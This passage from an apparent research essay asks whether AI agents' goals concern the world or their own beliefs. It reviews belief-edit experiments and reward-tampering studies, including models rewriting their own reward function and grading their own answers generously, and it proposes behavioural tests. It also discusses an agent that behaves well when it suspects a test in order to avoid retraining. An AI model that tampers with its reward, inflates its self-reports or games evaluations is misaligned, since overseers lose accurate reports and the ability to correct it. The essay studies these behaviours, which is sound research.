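But curiosity alone doesn't show that an agent wants certainty, because W will also give up some reward for information it can use. Kaelbling and colleagues show that, even when rewards depend only on the world, the most reward an agent can expect is a convex function of its belief. Roughly, an agent does better when it is sure, since it can then choose an action that suits the situation. In the two-room experiment, an agent that thinks each room equally likely has a 50% chance of getting the diamond, while one that knows the right room is certain to get it. Agent W should therefore give up as much as half the diamond's value to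 look into the rooms before it chooses. An agent that gave up reward to look once it had made its last choice would be better evidence of a desire for certainty, because it could no longer use the information.

### After the false belief is in place

A mid-trial belief edit lasts only until the agent opens the door. Suppose an experimenter instead gives the agent a lasting false belief, perhaps by further training, so that it is 99% sure it has the diamond no matter what it sees. You might expect R to be content with this and W to object.

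W has no reason to object, because it believes it almost certainly has the diamond. If offered another search, it sees only a 1% chance of gaining anything, and R makes the same calculation. If offered a repair that would make their beliefs accurate again, both expect it to confirm what they already think, so W has no special reason to accept. R has no special reason to refuse, since its expected confidence after the repair is still 0.99.

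Telling the agent about the edit doesn't distinguish W from R either. If the agent believes you, it loses the false belief. If it doesn't believe you, it acts as before. W and R would predict different choices only if you then offered to restore the false belief, and that would be a choice about a future belief.

So a choice can distinguish the two readings only if the agent makes it before its belief changes and foresees that the later belief will be false. If the agent mistook tampering for a reliable way of getting diamonds, W would also score tampering at 0.99 and choose it. The original experiment meets neither condition, since the agent has no choice about the edit and doesn't know it is happening. Behavioural tests need to offer the agent one of the exceptions in advance.

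### Edited game boards

Experiments on real networks have mostly tested whether the edits work. The best-known case, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained this small language model on 20 million random games of Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The model received each game only as a list of squares and learned to predict which moves would be legal next. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers also trained the model without any of the games that began with one of them, about a quarter of the total. The rate was still just 0.02%, so the model hadn't simply memorised games.

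Li and colleagues trained probes that could read the contents of a square from the model's activations with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different disc. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and wrong ones. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. Even for boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

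They had to repeat each edit at several layers in a row. In one case they show, the network restored the original disc in the next layer after the first edit. When an edit doesn't change behaviour, the network may therefore have undone it, which is a reason for caution about negative results.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) describes an easier method. The researchers found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Once they knew this, they could flip a disc by adding a fixed pattern to the activations. Flipping a disc this way cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one cut them from 2.73 to 0.02.

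*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) seems to oversimplify slightly when it describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where they could read the whole board correctly. Edits still worked late in the game, with about 0.11 errors, so they suspect that the network has several mechanisms for the same job. Similar representations do appear in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

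The Othello edits are good evidence that a network can have an internal state that works as a belief, because the network's predictions follow that state even when the state is wrong. The edits provide little evidence about goals, since Li and colleagues trained the network to predict legal moves and not to win.

The edits did reveal something close to a goal. For each square, Li and colleagues changed the network's representation of it and recorded how much less likely the network's top move became. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as you would expect if it had learned to predict good moves. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player might guess the first network's goal from these results alone. Belief edits can therefore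 show which features of a board guide a network's choices. But the results would be the same whether the network's goal referred to the board or to its own representation of the board, because the edits change only the representation.

### Edited cheese

Unlike Othello-GPT, the maze-solver that Mini and colleagues studied acts in an environment. Some of their results suggest that the channels they edited contain a belief about where the cheese is rather than a goal.

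During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. In later mazes, the agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, and it tended to ignore cheese that was far away. Mini and colleagues used three distances in each maze to predict which it would do, and were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. In their examples, the edits followed the same pattern. When they copied in channel activations from a maze with cheese near the corner, the agent went to that place, but it ignored the location when the cheese in the source maze was far from the corner. If the channels contained a destination, the agent should have gone wherever they pointed. Instead, it treated imaginary cheese like real cheese, as it should have if the channels contained a belief about the cheese.

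In another test, Mini and colleagues measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the agent's activations, then subtracted that change while the agent was running. The agent often behaved as though it couldn't see the cheese. Adding the same change didn't make the agent pursue the cheese more strongly. This is also easier to understand if the change carries information about the cheese rather than desire for it.

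If this is right, the maze experiment is a real case of an agent following an edited belief, so it doesn't favour either reading. One detail of the training might favour the reading on which the agent's goal refers to the world. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode at once, so the agent never had another step in which it could represent itself as having the cheese. That makes it hard to see how it could have learned to aim at representing itself that way, though it could still have learned to aim at representing itself as close to the cheese.

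Some models are designed to represent beliefs and desires separately. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that predicts where simulated agents are going, with one channel for what an agent believes and another for what it wants. One edit makes the belief channel represent the agent's destination as closed and similar places as open. The model's new predictions were consistent with where the simulator sent an agent in the same edited state. The separate channels avoid confusion about whether an edit changed a belief or a desire. But if an agent heading for a café goes to a different one after the edit, its choice is compatible both with wanting to be in a café and with wanting to believe that it is in one.

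### Decoded maps in a language model

In the navigation study by Arghal and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B formed false beliefs without any edit. The grids measured between 7 × 7 and 15 × 15 squares, and some were wide open while others were full of walls. The model received the whole grid at every step, so it had nothing to remember, and any false belief about the grid came from misreading it. The researchers provided the whole grid partly because language models did badly when some of it was hidden; even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking kept backtracking and walking toward known dead ends.

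Arghal and colleagues judged each move against the map they had decoded. They took the most likely square for the agent and the most likely square for the goal, then checked whether the move was on a shortest route between them. By this test, 82.5% of all the model's moves were right on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

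That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves fitted the real grid, and fewer fitted the map. Arghal and colleagues also checked the moves that were wrong on the map and found that between 61% and 87% of them were right on the real grid, depending on its size. So when the map and the model's move disagree, the map is often wrong, and the probe isn't giving an exact copy of what the model believes.

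The 57.9% figure also varies a lot with the layout: it is 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in mazes with no loops. Open grids often have several equally good moves, so a move that is wrong on the real grid is more likely to be right on a slightly different map. A maze with no loops normally has only one right move, so it is a more demanding test.

Arghal and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to reducing a blurry map to one square for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely positions, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the real grid did. This fits their suggestion that the model plans with some uncertainty about where things are, although allowing more positions also lets more moves count as right.

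They then tried to change the model's internal representation of the grid. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. While the model was working on one grid, they replaced some of its activations with those from the other. They did this at each of three layers and in several places: the text of the grid, the changed squares alone, and the points just before and just after the model's reasoning. In 456 attempts at a single layer, the model's move never changed. It changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the same move was best in both grids, the move stayed the same, so the replacement wasn't simply disrupting the model.

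Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that the information behind the model's choices is spread over many layers. This also makes the successful edits less like the one in the two-room experiment. Replacing every layer's activations in the grid's text is close to giving the model a different grid. Replacing them after the model has finished reasoning, just before it answers, may transfer the chosen move rather than a belief about the grid.

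Even a perfect map and a precise edit would not have shown whether the model's goal refers to the world or to its own internal representations. A false belief that arises by itself enters the formulas of W and R just as a planted one does, so both agents would make the same mistakes on the grid. The model also had no move in this task that would make its map show success without taking it to the goal.

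The study did find evidence of a goal that was not in the model's instructions. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the grid, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it toward the key. They suspect it had learned from other games to associate keys with progress. But both readings of that goal predict that the model will walk toward the key.

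## Behavioural tests that would separate the readings

The diamond agent's choices reveal its goal only when the agent can foresee a difference between whether it will have the diamond and whether it will later believe that it has it. An experimenter can turn each such case into an offer to the agent. In the tables below, agent W's score is its chance of having the diamond, and agent R's score is how confident it expects to be later that it has the diamond.

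### A false success that the agent understands

In one test, the experimenter offers the agent a headset that shows it a diamond it doesn't have and erases its memory of putting the headset on. Without the erasure, R wouldn't want the headset, because it would remember putting it on and wouldn't believe what it saw. Before the agent sets off down the hallway, the experimenter explains that it can either fetch the diamond as usual or put on the headset, which will leave it without the diamond but 99% sure that it has succeeded.

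| Option | Agent W | Agent R |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the diamond | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Put on the headset | 0 | 0.99 |

W fetches the diamond and R puts on the headset, provided that it expects the headset to work.

A refusal is weak evidence if the agent can't predict its own future beliefs. Before making the offer, the experimenter can check this by having the agent bet on whether it would have a diamond after using the headset and whether it would think it had one. Only an agent that bets "no" on the first and "yes" on the second has understood the offer. Without this check, the experimenter can mistake confusion for good behaviour. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put the language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking in a grid with a tile that could shut it down. The model scored very well on a hidden measure of not resisting shutdown, but only because it mistook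 the tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

The agent may also refuse to tamper because its developers trained it or told it not to, or because its design rules tampering out. In Everitt and Hutter's simulation, the agent that learned a utility function instead of maximising reward was honest because its design usually left it only honest options.

The experimenter can test for a trained taboo against tampering by offering a second headset, which delivers a real diamond but convinces the wearer that it has failed. W should accept this headset because it raises the chance of a diamond from 0.80 to 1. An agent that avoids anything resembling tampering will refuse both headsets.

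The agent might accept the headset because it is quicker than walking to a room, so the experimenter should also offer, as a control, a dummy headset that takes as long to use as the real one but doesn't change the agent's beliefs.

A harder problem is that the agent has never encountered a headset. The experimenter can let it watch other agents use one, or practise with one, but can't reward it during practice, because rewarding real diamonds would train it to be more like W and rewarding the wearer's confidence would train it to be more like R.

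### A success that the agent will forget

The taboo problem largely disappears if every option involves a false memory. Suppose the agent must press one of two buttons. If it presses the blue button, a real diamond goes to a museum, and the experimenter then rewrites the agent's memory so that it recalls failing. If it presses the red button, no diamond is sent, and the agent will recall succeeding. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent will fully trust its memory.

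| Outcome | Agent W | Agent R | An agent that wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond sent, agent remembers success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond sent, agent remembers failure (blue) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing sent, agent remembers success (red) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing sent, agent remembers failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

W presses blue and R presses red. A rule against altering memories gives the agent no reason to prefer either button.

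The diamond goes to a museum because the agent may have no use for a diamond it has forgotten. If W planned to sell the diamond tomorrow, it would need to remember having it, and so might have no reason to press blue. True memories are also useful for other tasks, so this should be the agent's last choice of the day. The bets are needed here as well, because R has no reason to press red if it expects its later self to recognise the memory as false. The agent can learn how the buttons work in practice trials, again without reward.

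The last column describes an agent that wants the museum to have the diamond and also wants to know about it. This agent is indifferent between the buttons, so an agent that presses them at random may have both goals rather than be confused. The experimenter can check by offering a choice between the first outcome and each of the others. An agent that wants both will always take the first, whereas W will be indifferent between the first outcome and a real success it doesn't remember, and R will be indifferent between the first outcome and a false memory of success.

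This test would be fairly easy to run on a language model that keeps its notes in a text file, because the experimenter would only have to edit the file. But language models are trained on a lot of text about people who prefer reality to a pleasant illusion, and might repeat the admired answer. The experimenter should therefore present the choice as part of a job with real consequences, not as a question about values.

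### An outcome that arrives after shutdown

Suppose the experimenter will shut the agent down permanently tonight, whatever it does. This removes any motive to stay running. The agent can pack the diamond for a courier, who has a 95% chance of getting it to the museum tomorrow, or send an empty box. Packing the diamond takes extra steps, which lower the agent's score by 0.05.

| Option | Agent W | R, if it scores tomorrow's belief | R, if it scores its last belief |
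|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the diamond | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Send an empty box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about its own beliefs may still act to influence events after its shutdown. If R scores the agent's last belief before shutdown, the agent wants to end the day confident that the diamond will arrive, and the easiest way to do that is to pack the diamond. The test therefore separates W only from a version of R that scores the agent's beliefs at the time of delivery, when it will have none.

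Even that version gives a weak prediction. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No path leads to cheese, so every path is equally good, and you can't distinguish aimless wandering from pursuit of cheese. R is in the same position after shutdown. Its only reason to prefer one action over another is the small downside of packing, and a habit of packing real diamonds could easily outweigh that.

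Sending the empty box is also ambiguous, because W might do it if its goal were only to get diamonds to museums by the end of each day. The control is to repeat the offer but leave the agent running and never tell it whether the diamond arrived. W with that daily goal sends the empty box both times, and the original W packs the diamond both times. The version of R that scores tomorrow's belief packs the diamond only if it will still be running, because otherwise it will have no belief to score.

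The experimenter also has to find out what the agent takes "shutdown" to mean. A conversation with a language model ends without anyone deleting the model, and other copies may carry on. A general instruction to do honest work could also make a language model pack the diamond, so the experimenter should compare versions with and without that instruction.

### Paying for accurate beliefs

An agent that gives something up to find out whether someone has edited its beliefs seems to care about the truth. Suppose the diamond agent is sure that the diamond is on the left. The experimenter tells it that there is a 20% chance that somebody has swapped this belief for its opposite, and offers to check. Without the check, the agent opens the left-hand door and has an 80% chance of finding the diamond, and the check raises that chance to 100%.

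| Offer | The most W would pay | The most R would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Check for an edit before opening a door | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Check for an edit after its last choice | 0 | 0 |
| Cancel a future edit that would make it stop searching, 99% sure it has the diamond | 0.80 | 0 (it would pay 0.19 to keep the edit) |
| Cancel the same edit after its last choice | 0 | 0 (it would pay 0.19 to keep the edit) |

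R gives up as much as W for the first check. R expects to see whether the room is empty, so to end up confident that it has the diamond it has to go to the right room.

A natural control is to make the offer when the agent has nothing left to do, so that accurate beliefs are no longer useful, but this also removes W's reason to pay. An agent that still pays may want certainty for its own sake, or it may be following an instruction to keep its beliefs accurate. The experimenter can test the second explanation by removing the instruction.

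The test works better if the edit has not happened yet and would make the agent falsely believe that it had succeeded. Before the agent has searched, W should give something up to cancel such an edit, and R should give something up to keep it. But this is essentially the headset test with the edit happening by default, so it needs the same controls.

If the agent doesn't pay for the first check, it may not understand that its own beliefs can be wrong in this way. The experimenter can offer to check its camera instead, again with a 20% chance of a fault that would send it to the wrong room. An agent that pays to check the camera but not its beliefs understands that equipment can be faulty but hasn't applied this to itself. The camera test also gives the agent practice in paying for checks.

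### Telling the agent about an edit

Suppose the agent was 90% sure that the diamond was on the left, and an edit has made it 90% sure that the diamond is on the right. The experimenter tells the agent about the edit, and the agent thinks there is a 95% chance that this is true. It should now be 86% confident that the diamond is on the left (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86).

| Option after the warning | Agent W | Agent R |
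|---|---|---|
| Open the left-hand door | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Open the right-hand door | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Accept a new edit that makes it 99% sure it already has the diamond | 0 | 0.99 |

W and R both correct for the edit and open the left-hand door. Only the new edit distinguishes them, and even there a refusal could again be the result of a trained taboo.

The warning is more useful as a test of understanding. If the agent ignores it, the experimenter can tell the agent that the diamond is on the left, without mentioning any edit. An agent that responds to this but not to the warning probably can't connect a statement about its beliefs with what it should do. An agent that ignores both may distrust the experimenter, or the edit may be overriding everything it is told. Giving the warning to an unedited agent would show whether the agent really uses the warning or has just learned to switch doors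 whenever someone mentions an edit.

### What researchers have run

Researchers have built several tests similar to the headset test, but most lack its controls. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world that stores an agent's reward as the distance between two blocks. The agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object, while the simulator separately records the true reward.

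*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) trained agents to collect apples in this world. A standard reinforcement-learning agent, which learned from the blocks, corrupted its reward in 78% of episodes and got an average true score of 1.0. An agent that learned from the true reward disturbed the blocks as much in 6% of episodes and averaged 14.8.

This is strong evidence that training on a corruptible reward can produce tampering, but much weaker evidence about what the agent wanted. The agent was rewarded for throwing the blocks throughout training, so it could have learned to throw them without understanding that the resulting reward was false. The blocks are also part of the world, so an agent that just wanted them far apart would have a useless but world-directed goal.

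*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes another tampering option, a bucket that makes every tomato plant in a garden look watered. It reports that two standard learning algorithms got high reward there but did badly on the true measure. Çağatan and Zhao gave language models a text version. GPT-5-mini got an average observed reward of 13.26 but a true score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both. The prompts listed the available actions but didn't mention the goal or explain the bucket, so the models may not have known that the tomatoes were dry. In a different grid, where a boat should complete laps, telling the Qwen model to complete them raised its true score from −9.06 to 21.96.

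Language models have also tampered with their reward function directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In under 1% of cases, the models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. Further training against gaming didn't eliminate this. But this result is about reward, and an agent might seek reward without caring what it believes.

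*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes the benchmark that comes closest to testing whether an agent will give up reward for accurate beliefs. Four language models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, such as one used in healthcare. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. In one set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when there was no penalty for doing so. When inspecting it lost them 60 points, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 72% of the time, GPT-5.5 33%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 32% and o3 18%.

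The evidence was about the system, not the models' own beliefs, and the models still had a decision to make, so R would also have had a reason to pay. Wording can also matter a lot in this benchmark. GPT-5.5 inspected more often, 55% of the time instead of 33%, when the scenario said that inspecting would create a duty to fix any problem and might delay or cancel the launch.

None of these experiments gives an agent the chance to pursue a success it will forget or an outcome after its own shutdown, lets it check its own beliefs, or warns it that someone has edited them. Other researchers may have run such tests. All four look feasible with language models, at least in a crude form.

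### An agent with both goals

An agent could care about the diamond and also about believing that it has one. Let w be the weight it gives to its later confidence:

Score = (1 − w) × chance of having the diamond + w × expected later confidence

The headset test can easily miss such a mixture. Putting on the headset scores 0.99w and fetching the diamond scores 0.80, so the agent puts on the headset only if w is above about 0.81. An agent that gave its own beliefs a weight of 0.75 would still fetch the diamond, and you might wrongly conclude that its goal was purely world-directed.

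A better test varies how much tampering lowers the agent's real chance of having the diamond. Suppose that tampering always makes the agent 99% confident that it has the diamond but lowers the real chance from 0.80 to 0.80 − x. Its confidence rises by 0.19, so an agent that gives weight w to its confidence and 1 − w to the real chance tampers if 0.19w is greater than (1 − w)x. The experimenter starts with x at zero and raises it until the agent stops tampering.

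| Weight on its own confidence (w) | Largest real chance it would give up (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.81 or more | 0.80 (all of it) |

If the agent switches at x = 0.19, for example, it gives the two goals equal weight.

The calculation assumes that the agent weighs probabilities properly, but Tafveez's results cast doubt on this. If every undetected problem causes a failure and inspecting takes 60 points, inspecting is worthwhile only when the chance of a problem is above 40%. Raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% raised no model's inspection rate by more than 21 percentage points across the benchmark, even though the models nearly always justified inspecting by its expected value. They responded much more strongly to the number of points it took to inspect.

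For language models, an experimenter would probably do better to charge a fixed price for tampering and leave the real chance unchanged. An agent would pay up to 0.19w, so the experimenter could calculate w from the price at which it stopped tampering. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gives a rough precedent for using prices, in which the interactions that a model said it valued most earned it only 2 coins, while hostile or critical ones earned the most.

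Limited planning can look like a mixed goal. Some of the agents that collected apples considered only the immediate approval they would get for each action, and they tampered only when the blocks were on their path. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* describes one such agent that gathered apples until it came across one of the blocks, threw it, and went back to the task. An agent that can't plan a detour will never make one, however much it would gain, so the lack of detours doesn't show that its preference for tampering is weak. The experimenter should therefore check that the agent makes equally long detours for real diamonds.

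Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, report what looks like a mixture of the two kinds of goal. They trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. On summarising news articles, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give itself nearly full marks while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Mistral-7B also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward.

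That seems doubtful, because right answers earned no extra reward in this condition. Mistral may simply have kept an ability it already had. The model also didn't have to give up accuracy to get a high grade, so we can't tell from its behaviour how it would trade one for the other. Africa and Ting did include a good control, in which models graded themselves but the grade had no effect on the reward. These models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so a good part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence.

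The formula also assumes that the agent adds its two goals together. The agent that wanted the museum to have the diamond and wanted to know about it would give up nothing for false confidence, since it places no value on confidence without a diamond. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) uses a rat that wants several pieces of cheese to make a similar distinction between blending the behaviours that suit separate goals and acting on a single goal that combines them.

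### How much behaviour can reveal

Even a perfect record of an agent's past choices may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for agents that choose the best action according to their world model, assuming the model correctly predicts the effects of their actions in training.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI prefers B. It then has to treat patients who are also taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models that are equally consistent with everything in training make different predictions about these patients. One predicts that B will help 80% of them and A 20%, while the other predicts that A will help 80% and B 40%. You can't tell which treatment the AI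 will choose, even if you know its goal exactly.

Bellot and colleagues also show that past behaviour sometimes rules out a choice, depending on how common the new conditions were in training. But if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. So in the headset test, neither reading predicts whether the agent will put on the headset unless the agent knows exactly what the headset does.

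Prediction is harder when you don't know what the agent wants. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has learned a proxy for its intended goal. If you know nothing about how the proxy relates to the goal, you can't predict what the AI will do in new situations. It helps to know that the proxy is satisfied in, say, 90% of the cases where the goal is, but in the medical example this doesn't rule out either treatment, and by their formula even 100% wouldn't.

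For the diamond agent, the proxy is believing that it has the diamond. The agent nearly always believes this when it does have the diamond, but you can't infer from that how it would value the false belief that the headset offers.

The limit applies to predicting unseen choices, and an experimenter can observe more of the agent's choices. Bellot and colleagues prove that observing an agent in several environments gives tighter predictions than observing it in one. Arghal and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's result that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal completely, but under strong assumptions that they think language models are unlikely to satisfy. One of these assumptions is that the agent can observe everything relevant, which rules out the false beliefs that would separate W from R. So experiments can narrow down the diamond agent's goal, but if it refuses one headset,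 it may still accept a subtler one.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a more basic objection. One measure they criticise, by MacDermott and colleagues, counts an agent as directed at a goal to the extent that you can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a score describes how well a model fits the agent rather than an objective property of the agent. They also raise the problem of telling which extra conditions belong to a goal.

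*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that a formal measure at least makes the interpretation explicit, because using one requires specifying which candidate goals are being compared. That reply is reasonable here, since the experimenter can compare W with R without listing every possible goal, and the forgetting test shows that adding a condition such as "and knows about it" can change what an agent chooses. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They also describe a method that first measures what an agent can do and then measures how much of that ability it uses for a given goal, which would help separate unwillingness from incompetence.

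*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) raises a further problem with testing language models, which can play many roles. A model that refuses the headset while playing a conscientious assistant might accept it while playing someone else. An experimenter can repeat the test with different roles, but if the model's choice changes with the role, the result is more informative about the role than about the model.

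*Position* (2026) defends behavioural tests as a complement to looking inside the network, which some people would prefer to do instead. It argues that findings about a network's internal workings are hard to translate into a description of how it will behave across many situations.

The objection that is hardest to answer by behaviour alone is that the agent may be bluffing. In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, two mice are looking for the same cheese. If one runs the wrong way, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. The experimenter may be in a similar position with the diamond agent. If R suspects a test, and expects the experimenter to retrain any agent that puts on the headset, it may fetch the diamond today to have a better chance of using a headset later. The experimenter can make the offer look like ordinary work, or make it the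 agent's last choice so that it gains nothing by waiting, but either precaution works only if the agent believes it.

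## How the same question was tested in people

Philosophers and psychologists had long asked whether people want anything outside their own minds before anyone asked the same question about trained agents. Two of their methods resemble the tests for the diamond agent. Philosophers asked people to imagine a machine much like the headset, and psychologists gave people both a chance to help a stranger in pain and an easier way to stop feeling bad about the stranger.

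### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain while it seemed to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, closes some loopholes. You would enter for life and wouldn't remember entering. Everyone else could have a machine too, so you wouldn't need to stay outside to help them.

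The argument from the machine goes like this:

1. The machine would give you better experiences than your real life will.
2. If good experiences were all you wanted, you would have no reason to refuse it.
3. Most people would refuse it, even when they understand what it does.
4. So most people want something besides good experiences.

Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. Refuting hedonism requires a further step, from what people want to what is good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this step as an inference to the best explanation, namely that reality matters to so many people because it is valuable. If you only want to know what people's goals are about, you can stop at step 4.

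Someone who wants "good experiences" might want pleasure, or might want to believe that their projects had succeeded. The second goal is closer to agent R's. The machine supplies both, so refusing it is evidence against both.

One reply is that people refuse because the idea of the machine upsets them now. If so, they are still avoiding an unpleasant state of mind, but a present one. Nozick told readers to ignore this distress, but it may still affect their choice, just as people put off going to the dentist even when they know they would be better off going. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that present distress plausibly has some influence, but that there is no known evidence that it explains most refusals.

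### Reversing the choice

For decades, philosophers mostly took step 3 for granted. Weijers (2013) tested it in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* Of the 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students in the study, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard thought there might be another reason for this preference. In Nozick's story, staying in touch with reality also means keeping your life as it is. De Brigard's 2010 study separated the two by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man in sunglasses comes to your door, says your whole life has been a computer program, and asks if you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard gave three versions to 72 American undergraduates, 24 per version.

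| What the student learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

People who care about reality for its own sake should choose it whichever side they start on, while people who only want things to stay as they are should stay put both times. The students' answers fell in between. In another version, which stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59% stayed. De Brigard attributed these results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for the way things already are. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that risk aversion may also play a part.

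The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% of people chose reality after the reversal, but that was the version in which real life meant prison, which gave them a strong reason to choose the machine. A fairer comparison is between the 84% who chose reality in Nozick's story and the roughly 50% who chose it when real life was pleasant or unknown. These figures still come from different groups of students, because De Brigard never tested Nozick's original story. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversal does not remove the bias but makes it favour the machine.

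Weijers tried to remove the bias from both sides with a story about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, and 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's story.

Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 percentage points of this difference to removing distractions from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and another 12 to dividing Boris's past between the machine and reality. So the status quo mattered, but misunderstandings probably mattered about as much. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the story rules out, such as a worry that the machine might malfunction.

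### What people would pay for reality

The machine offers Boris a much more enjoyable life, so someone who chooses it for him may still think that reality matters, but that pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and put the question to 81 people recruited online. This time, 73 chose reality for Boris.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Rowland's result is badly undermined because people had no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. Two points together seem to answer this objection well enough. Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who thought the lives equally good should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

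The survey shows less about how much reality matters to people. When the lives are equally happy, choosing reality means giving up no happiness, so even someone who thinks it probably doesn't matter may as well choose it. Rowland's and Weijers' surveys together work like the test that varies what the diamond agent gives up by tampering. More than 90% of people chose reality when they lost no pleasure by it, and 45% did when they had to give up a lot of pleasure. A survey that tested only one of these choices could have made people look like pure hedonists or like people who care greatly about reality.

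Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that De Brigard's students were rational to stay in the machine, because leaving meant losing everyone they knew. Weijers later tested how much relationships matter by surveying American adults recruited online. Of 140 people offered a permanent place in a machine, 42% said accepting would be best for them. Another 101 people got the same offer but were told that all their friends and family had already gone into separate machines, and 68% of them said they should accept.

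Weijers concludes that people don't value reality much if their families aren't in it. That is a fair summary, but it doesn't mean that people care only about their own experiences. Both versions of the machine offered improved copies of friends and family, so the experience of having them around was the same. The versions differed in whether the real friends and family were still outside the machine. If that difference led some people to turn the machine down, their goals were about those real people and were therefore world-directed, even if these people don't care about "reality" in general.

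The choice was hypothetical for all of these people, because nobody has built the machine. Smith doubts that survey respondents can get into the state of mind of someone who really faces the decision.

### Taking Elaine's place

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran experiments in which people made choices they believed were real. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) sets out the hypothesis that feeling empathy for someone produces an ultimate desire to benefit that person, meaning one that isn't a means to something else you want. The obvious rival hypothesis is that watching someone suffer is unpleasant, and you help to stop feeling bad. Both motives normally lead to helping, because helping ends both the other person's suffering and your own distress.

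Batson's group separated the desire to help someone from the desire to end one's own distress by letting people escape that distress by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes their 1981 experiment. Each student watched what seemed to be live video of another student, Elaine, getting electric shocks while she worked on a task. The video was really a recording of an actor. Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the student whether they would take her place.

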